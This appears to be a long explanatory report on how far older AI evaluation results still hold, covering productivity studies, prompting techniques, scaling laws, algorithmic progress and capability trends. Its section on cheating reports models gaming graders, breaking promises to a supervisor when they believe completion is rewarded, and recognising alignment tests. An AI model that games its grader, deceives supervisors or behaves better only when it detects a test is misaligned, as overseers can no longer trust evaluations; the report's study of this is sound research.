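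Studies can avoid this problem by comparing two models, so that every participant gets to use AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because there was only one task, participants couldn't hold any back, but the result may not apply to other work.

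A much larger study of ordinary work found almost no difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

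Like a saturated benchmark, that measure had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already got nearly 93% of their changes merged within a week, and in a sample of about 2,000 changes, 95% of the merges were done by the person who wrote the change. A ceiling can't explain why these developers also proposed about as many changes per day during the suspension (5.0) as before it (4.8) or after it (5.2). But Hua had no reliable control group for that count, and the developers had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it.

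Both results can be right, because a developer who finishes a given task faster may take on harder work instead of submitting more changes. A May 2026 note by METR similarly distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value. Anyone applying an old productivity result needs to know which of these it measured.

It still seems true, as the first trial warned, that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported change in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubts that the gain is that large.

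### Advice on prompting

Prompting advice is easier to retest because the tests need no human participants. Microsoft's Medprompt, a 2023 method for GPT-4, combined popular techniques. It added similar solved questions to the prompt, had the model reason step by step, and took the most common answer from several runs, with the answer options shuffled each time. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five solved examples in the prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt.

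A year later, Nori and colleagues, some of whom had developed Medprompt, tested its parts on o1-preview. The model scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt, and adding five solved examples lowered its score. Across all the benchmarks, examples lowered scores on average, and a more detailed task description raised them slightly. Only the majority vote raised the score on every benchmark.

This is probably because o1-preview had learned in training to reason step by step, so prompts no longer had to bring this out. It still made random errors, and voting over several answers corrects some of them. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024) also found that in programming, prompting techniques did little or nothing for o1-mini, but feedback from running its code still helped. Techniques that give a model new information or more computation may therefore outlast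 those that only tell it how to think.

There are exceptions. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), step-by-step prompts improved GPT-5-Thinking's results on a planning task but worsened those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini gave no solution or asked for clarification much more often with these prompts.

The pattern is also uneven among non-reasoning models. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested three pairs of older and newer models on 195 programming tasks. The table shows how each technique changed the number of tasks solved compared with a plain prompt, averaged over three runs. The technique in the last column combines step-by-step instructions with examples of right and wrong reasoning.

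| Model | Two solved examples | Step by step | Right and wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +10% | −1% | +8% |
| GPT-4o | +3% | −2% | +9% |
| Qwen2 7B | −6% | −3% | −5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2% | −1% | +6% |
| Mistral 7B | +11% | +10% | +7% |
| Mistral Large | +12% | −4% | +12% |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that much of what prompts used to supply is now built into newer GPT models. The drop in the benefit of solved examples fits that explanation, but step-by-step instructions didn't help even GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their benefit couldn't have dropped in the same way. The instructions helped Mistral 7B but not Mistral Large, which has about 17 times as many parameters, so size may explain that difference better than age.

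Most of these effects are also small enough for a change in the test set-up to hide them. In an earlier study of GPT-4o on the same 195 tasks, solved examples raised the score from 47.7% to 51.6%. When Rudyk and colleagues repeated this part, also with GPT-4o, the score rose from 42.3% to 43.6%, a gain only a third as large. Researchers who mean to change only the model can therefore mistake a difference in set-up for a sign that the finding has aged, unless they also rerun the old model.

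Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports that a prompt forbidding outside knowledge and common sense helped GPT-4o with school mathematics problems but hurt GPT-5. Compared with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, it raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97% and lowered GPT-5's from 96.4% to 94.0%. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come, so she needs 12 bags for 16 invited guests. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice and got nine. The stricter prompt prevented this mistake.

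This is weak evidence for a general rule. The GPT-4o comparison used 100 problems, so the difference is four answers. Khan also lists the GPT-5 version as a preview dated October 2024, ten months before GPT-5 came out, so it is unclear which model produced the second result.

A prompt can also make answers look better without making them correct more often. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how well models plan experiments, explicit four-step instructions raised all nine models' scores for one kind of reasoning. But the results don't show that the models found the correct explanation more often.

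A prompt that works on an older model is worth testing again on a newer one without the old instructions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi quotes guidance that prompts for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5.

### The public and medical questions

The Oxford study of health advice mentioned earlier tested people and models together. Participants acted out medical scenarios and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for help, while a control group used other sources, such as Google. Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, uses the results to show which findings about obsolete models are still worth reading. By his account, people identified at least one relevant condition at these rates:

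| Source of help | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42–54% |
| Llama 3 | 39–50% |
| Command R+ | 34–40% |
| Control group | 55–67% |

Reiter considers the ranking of the three models the least useful result. GPT-4o did better than Command R+, but that doesn't show a later GPT model will beat Command R+'s successor. He finds it more useful that none of the models matched the control group, because the best score shows how close a problem is to being solved. The most useful result, in his view, is a weakness all three shared. They did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly than when participants described it, so they had enough medical knowledge but didn't get what they needed from the conversation.

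Reiter is right that a newer model's success has to be shown, but so does its failure. The low scores come from three 2024 systems, so they can't establish that current chatbots are worse than a search engine. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions, and the search engine has probably changed too.

Reiter also suggests that a failure common to several models may reveal a fundamental limitation of the technology. That inference is risky when the models come from the same period, since they may share the failure only because developers trained them in similar ways. None of these three models was a reasoning model. Agents in 2023 typically repeated failed actions, but o1, a reasoning model, rarely did.

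The most durable lesson is that a model's score on written scenarios can greatly overstate how much it helps people. The older models already did well on the written scenarios, so only another test with people, not a higher exam score, could show that a newer model no longer has this problem.

Such a test might also find that people now write to chatbots differently. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more fragmentary and less polite. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from saying explicitly what the system should do to leaving it to infer the request. The prompts come from conversations that users chose to share, so they may not be typical, and they aren't specifically about health. But if patients also leave more unsaid, a chatbot has to be better at drawing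 out symptoms to do as well as before.

### Cheating and other behaviour

Abilities mostly improve from one model to the next, but behaviour doesn't change in a consistent direction. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its ability, and they think the tendency comes from training. A more capable successor may therefore cheat more or less than the model it replaces. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same plain harness, so Sol's rate would overstate how much the others cheat.

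*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that training can change this kind of behaviour. The researchers studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, to find out whether the model did what its developers wanted or what it believed the grader, the program that scores its answers, would reward.

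These two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so the team separated them in three steps:

1. They wrote thousands of documents describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second set of documents reversed the two preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and compared how often each copy broke it.

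| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. In 14 separate coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later copies also followed the grader's preferences more on average, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. These copies had no safety training, so their rates can't be taken as rates for the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have made the models think more about honesty in general, so the gaps between rates are more informative than the individual rates.

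The table shows how ordinary safety tests could mislead. If both copies believed that a test rewarded honesty, the late copy would break 9% of its promises and the early copy 24%, so the late copy would look safer. But the late copy broke 87% of its promises when it believed the grader wanted the task finished.

Recent models are also better at recognising such tests. *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a note by Girit, Hariharan and Shor that METR published in November 2026, examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. It found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. An old safety test may therefore give a less trustworthy result for a new model than it did for the old one, even though the tasks are the same.

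Unlike in capability tests, a bad result in a safety test is stronger evidence than a good one. Misbehaviour in a realistic test shows that the behaviour is possible, but when a model behaves well, the tester may only have missed the conditions that cause misbehaviour. A bad result from an earlier model is still a useful warning while developers use similar training, though it doesn't show how often a new model will misbehave. A good result offers little reassurance about the model's successor, or even about a later stage of the same training run. Developers therefore need to test the version they intend to release, and to vary both the task and what the model believes about the grader.

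### Questions to ask about an old result

- Did the system succeed or fail? If it succeeded, did anyone check for cheating? If it failed, how hard did the testers try to bring out the ability?
- Which model, harness, effort setting and budget produced the result, and which of these have changed?
- Is there a known cause, and would newer training or tools remove it?
- If several models gave the same result, did they differ in training, or did they all come from the same period?
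- Does the result depend on what people do, and have their habits, their tasks or their alternatives to AI changed?
- Is it about an ability or a behaviour? For a behaviour, has anyone tested the exact version now in use?
- If someone has repeated the test, could the measure still show a difference, and did they rerun the old model too?

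## Does training compute still predict ability when methods change?

When the training recipe stays the same, compute predicts a model's loss closely. It predicts test scores less well, and it has done worst in mathematics, where developers kept finding better ways to train. Forecasters often account for better methods by counting them as extra compute. But estimates of how much to add differ enormously, and part of the gain credited to better methods seems to come from the growth of compute itself.

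### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss of a large training run from the results of many smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) fitted the best-known early ones, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, data and compute, and details such as the number of layers hardly mattered. The paper also found that as compute C increased, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. A developer with a thousand times more compute would want a model 155 times as large but only 6.5 times as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

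Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and got a different answer. They described the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink. Compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. The loss is lowest when N and D both grow roughly as C^0.5, which means that a thousand times more compute calls for about 32 times as much of each.

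To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as the earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the formula's constants as E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the formula explains Chinchilla's better results. Gopher's limited size adds 0.050 to its loss and its limited text adds 0.132, for a total of 0.182. For Chinchilla, the same two terms add 0.082 and 0.075, for a total of 0.157.

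The refit was needed because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. Their constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The refitted constants give about 20, close to the results of the two other methods in the original paper.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found out why the two laws disagreed. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected the set-up step by step. The table shows how the best model size grew with compute on one of their two datasets. (Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they adjusted to 0.73.)

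| Set-up | Exponent of C |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

The original set-up distorted the results for small models most. It left out about 90% of the computation in the smallest models but only 10% in the largest. Its warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, was longer than the whole ideal training run of some small models. Better settings reduced the loss of small models a lot and that of larger ones only slightly, which was enough to change the slope of the line. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference to the decay of the learning rate, but that explains little of it.

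The reproduced law fits its own data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999, but leads to poor choices for larger models. A close fit shows only that a law describes the training recipe and range of compute used to produce its data.

Developers also no longer follow Chinchilla's ratio. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that frontier models train on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla optimum for their size. A small model trained for longer costs more to train but less to run, and the formula covers only the cost of training.

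### Counting better methods as compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a better method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. According to the refitted formula, a 45-billion-parameter model trained on 924 billion tokens would match Gopher's loss with about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what Gopher used. Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between parameters and training tokens therefore has a gain of 2 over Gopher's.

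Forecasters multiply actual compute by the efficiency gains from better methods to get "effective compute". If a developer's compute grows fourfold in a year while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Forecasters then read the expected performance off the old scaling curve.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the gain from better methods for pretraining as a whole. It took results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and token becomes more effective every year at a constant rate. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. From 2014 to 2023, this amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure that later work quotes for 2012 to 2023. Actual compute grew about a millionfold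 from 2014 to 2023, so it contributed more than better methods did.

Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, because nothing in their data directly shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which over nine years means a gain of between a few hundred-fold and several million-fold. They also can't separate better algorithms from better data, and they assume that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho describes Parker Whitfill's objection to that assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the true rate of growth could be up to nine times slower.

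### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Most components gave less than a 2-fold gain. Rotary position encoding, for example, gave a 1.44-fold gain. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before transformers, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory.

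Multiplying the separate gains implies that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues measured all the changes together, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. They suggest that an old component works worse in a modern model than it did among the parts it was designed for, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates the value of each replacement.

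In training runs at a range of sizes, the transformer's loss fell as C^−0.093 and the LSTM's as C^−0.067, where C is training compute and the unavoidable loss E has been subtracted. Because the exponents differ, the transformer's gain, meaning how many times more compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss, grows with scale. On these fits, it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

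Switching from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's also helps more as compute grows, because Kaplan's rule moves further from the optimum. With the refitted constants, the gain is a factor of 2.4 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 6.6 at Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

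The two gains that grow with scale account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The 3.7 comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded constants, and using 2.4 instead would lower the total to a little over 2,000.

These totals are rough. The experiments used models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the totals depend on extrapolating the LSTM results over about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, so the study doesn't rule out 22,000. The training sequences were only 128 tokens long, and transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts. The study covers only pretraining and includes no experiments on data or mixtures of experts. Kaplan and colleagues went wrong by extending a line from small models, and this reconstruction could be wrong for the same reason. The finding that separate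 gains overlap is more secure because it needs no extrapolation.

If a method's efficiency gain grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as an old one today, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer adopts the new method, then raises compute tenfold a year for three years and changes nothing else. The gain over the old method rises from 10-fold to 80-fold, which looks like 100% progress a year, but there is no progress relative to the developer's own method of three years earlier, because it is the same method. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but by 0% relative to dense transformers, because its efficiency gain over dense transformers is twofold at every scale.

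This undermines the usual calculation of effective compute, which treats growth in compute and growth in efficiency as separate. If larger compute budgets produced much of the past growth in efficiency, slower growth in compute would also slow growth in efficiency.

Scale can't explain all the progress, though. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely cause. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that even reinforcement learning succeeded partly because of data, since pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

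Patel and Han tested the role of data directly. They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. These gains overlap too, because the joint improvement of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two. The models were small and the benchmarks fairly easy, and Patel and Han think that careful data filtering may matter less for large models.

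### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular task. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a mathematics problem right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem 12% of the time. At 95% per step it solves it 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Smooth improvement in prediction can therefore produce a long period of low scores followed by a rapid rise.

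A small difference in loss can also accompany a large difference in benchmark scores. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the exam questions in MMLU, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Post-training further weakens the link between loss and scores.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, avoided loss altogether. (They aren't the Zhang and colleagues who studied harnesses.) They related pretraining compute directly to the scores of post-trained open-weight models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve of the form

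q(C) = y₀ + H · σ(a + b · log₁₀ C)

where σ is the logistic function from the section on comparing systems, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve and H is the height of the rise. They chose the constants so that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score at or below the curve, which makes it an estimate of the best score that developers can realistically reach. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this limit is 56% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, 42% on the science questions in GPQA and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

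They then fitted the limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. The coverage error is the share of newer models at or below the old limit, minus the intended 98%. This error stayed within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. In mathematics, the limit kept rising.

An error of two points is large when only 2% of models should be above the limit, because it means that 4% are above it, or none. Even a flat limit that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, against 2.2 for the S-curve. The periods were only about three months apart, and the check covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both. It is therefore weak evidence about much larger models or forecasts several years ahead.

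In a second test covering a longer period, Zhang and colleagues ran about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. These mostly stayed below the old limits, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. All the models went through the original leaderboard's test procedure, which makes the scores comparable but may understate the ability of models that need to reason at length.

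The improvement varies widely by subject. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated limit for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this is probably due to compute, since developers now train models of the same size on more text. But larger models keep a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, so better training hasn't made up for smaller size on tests of knowledge as much as it has in math.

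### Gains made after pretraining

In 2023, forecasts based on compute mostly ignored what developers did after pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used results from other papers to estimate the "compute-equivalent gain" of such improvements, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to improve performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5 times, and some more than 20 times. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

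In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to check them, picked the one to submit. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. However, each submitted answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce, so much of the compute saved in training was used to produce answers instead.

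The size of a gain depends heavily on the test. InstructGPT's training improved instruction following as much as multiplying pretraining compute by more than 3,900 would have, but it gave no gain on many other language tasks. For one combination of techniques on MATH, a simple extrapolation gave a multiple of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Such a large multiple may mainly mean that extra pretraining barely helps on the test, so almost any other improvement looks enormous when measured in pretraining compute.

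Newer work supports the claim that post-training matters, but post-training no longer always takes little compute, because developers now use far more for reinforcement learning. A 2025 estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates the gain from moving to reasoning models with the gain from about ten times the pretraining compute, though each answer costs substantially more. The benefit also varies by subject. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the post-trained limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following.

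Epoch AI's best guess is that all improvements in training, including post-training, together yield a 10-fold gain each year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. It also says too little information on post-training compute is public to establish a reliable trend.

### What a compute forecast leaves out

Pretraining compute doesn't measure data quality, how much reinforcement learning followed, how long the model reasons before it answers or which harness it runs in. The last two can change a score even when the weights stay the same. A larger pretraining run can also disappoint. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing in February 2025, when reasoning models were improving quickly by other means.

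Adding an allowance for better methods makes a forecast more complete but much less precise. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute of notable models, or 17 times in two years. Epoch AI's interval for gains from better methods compounds to between 4 and 2,500 times over the same period. Effective compute would then grow between about 70 and 42,000 times, and nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about methods. Even this calculation assumes that compute and efficiency grow independently.

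Compute is still a reasonable starting point for predicting loss under a familiar training recipe, or scores on knowledge tests. For mathematics and other work that a program can check, limits fitted to past models are more likely to be too low. A forecaster should then estimate pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute separately, and state which older method any efficiency gain is measured against.

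## Do capability trends continue through a change of method?

Test scores kept rising when developers switched to reasoning models, and on most measures they rose faster than before. A forecast made in March 2025 by extending METR's long-run trend would have correctly predicted continued progress, but by November 2026 it would have been too low by a factor of almost four.

### The case for a smooth trend

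In an invented example, each new training method adds 10 points to the best score over two years. It adds 1 point in the first half-year, 4 in each of the next two and 1 in the last. If a new method arrives every year, two are always in use, and together they add 5 points every half-year. Someone who followed only the best score wouldn't notice when a method stopped adding points.

Real methods overlap less neatly, but developers kept improving their data and architectures while reinforcement learning grew. Investment also grew fairly steadily, so the most promising method got more computing power each year. Trend lines look smoother still because they usually follow the best system at each date, so a disappointing release such as GPT-4.5 leaves no dip.

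METR's time horizons are the best-known example. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, although the data for individual benchmarks were noisy.

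*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method makes a steady trend almost inevitable, because with a logistic curve each extra task a model solves extends the exponential trend, and because METR adds only models likely to push the frontier. The first point doesn't explain a steady trend over time. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the calculation of a horizon doesn't use release dates, so a year without better models would show up as a flat stretch. The second point is sound, because leaving out weaker models hides methods that stalled.

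### The case for breaks

The smooth trend in the invented example depends on methods arriving on schedule and being equally strong. If one method is twice as strong as the others, progress rises from 5 points per half-year to 9 and then falls back. If the next method comes a year late, progress drops to 4 points and then to 1. Nothing guarantees that real methods will be so regular, or that investment will keep its pace. In a trend over time, the date stands in for money, researchers and ideas, so the trend can break when any of these changes pace.

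An apparent break in a trend can also come from the scale used to measure it. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units of constant size, so nobody can say whether one gain was larger than another. For example, METR's tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. The best horizon went from under 4 minutes in 2023 to an hour in early 2025, so part of the speed-up in those years may reflect the tasks. This can't explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

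### Epoch AI's test

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for a break in trend: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. A straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon means a constant doubling time.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, y = a + bt. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third was a line with one bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five accelerated continuously. The most extreme was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀.

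A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data they hadn't seen:

1. It fitted each curve to the earliest results only.
2. It compared the curve's predictions with the results of the next six months.
3. It added one more result to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out.

The two separate lines predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions when it used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only record-setting models, and when it tried two versions with daily data.

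On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, although its record could be too short to show a break. The three measures that sped up aren't independent evidence, because they cover similar subjects, and the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks.

The two-line model is also limited as a forecasting tool, because forecasters need results from several reasoning models to fit the second line. Almost no such results existed when o1-preview came out in September 2024, so the model could have helped a forecaster recognise the break within months, but not predict it.

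### A sudden break or steady acceleration?

On each of the three measures, several of the accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. This matters for forecasting because progress would continue at the new rate after a single break, but would keep getting faster under steady acceleration.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's results up to GPT-5.2, using four possible shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts diverge. The table shows when three of them predict the 50% time horizon will pass two thresholds, with 95% intervals. The fourth levels off and almost never reaches either threshold.

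| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic acceleration | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The three dates for month-long tasks are within ten months of one another, but those for the longer threshold are up to two and a half years apart. These fits use only the models in METR's revised data. When the reanalysis included older models, the trend had a visible kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. The kink is evidence of a past break in the trend, but it doesn't show whether growth since then has been steady or accelerating.

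### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out long reasoning, which used more inference compute. In Epoch AI's data, a model usually has all of these changes or none.

Suppose reasoning models score 10 points higher than the old trend predicts. Attributing all 10 points to reinforcement learning would fit the data as well as attributing 4 to it and 6 to inference compute. Separating the effects would require models that have one change without the others, such as a model with heavy reinforcement learning that has to answer briefly. Even then, the effects might not be fully separable, because reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of long reasoning.

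It's also unclear whether the speedup began with reasoning models. In its original study, METR saw signs that the doubling time had already fallen to about four months in 2024, when several of the leading models weren't reasoning models.

How long the speed-up can last depends on what caused it. If most of it came from the rapid early growth of reinforcement learning compute, progress could slow again as that growth levels off. More inference compute makes every answer more expensive, so customers' budgets limit it. Better training data might not face either limit.

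### A possible second speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on AECI, an index of benchmark scores. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025, and an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times for the broader speed-up in capabilities.

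METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of this, but has no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Part of the 1.9 could come from the earlier break, because the comparison period includes both Anthropic's last models without reasoning and its first models with it. If progress ran at one rate for the first 11 months of that period and at 2.5 times that rate ever since, the average for the period would be about 1.6 times the original rate. Progress after October 2025 would then look about 1.5 times as fast as before, even though nothing had changed that month. A one-off jump when reasoning arrived would raise the earlier average and make this effect smaller.

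Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than to more research effort. He points out that anyone who doubts AI's contribution has to attribute more of the speed-up to easier progress, since something must explain it. The two causes lead to different forecasts, because help from AI could grow as models improve, while an easy source of gains may run out.

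### METR's results in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

Models were weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer quickly. Judgement may still be improving, since Kinniment and colleagues also found progress on tasks that are hard to score, and the evaluation-design test can't detect improvement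 in designs that still aren't useful.

It is unclear how far the 3.6-month figure applies outside such tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds much shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work.

METR's doubling times also depend on how long people take to do the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed only about three people per task, recruited them mostly through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour. METR also paid bonuses for fast work, but Witkin thinks slow work still paid better for most participants.

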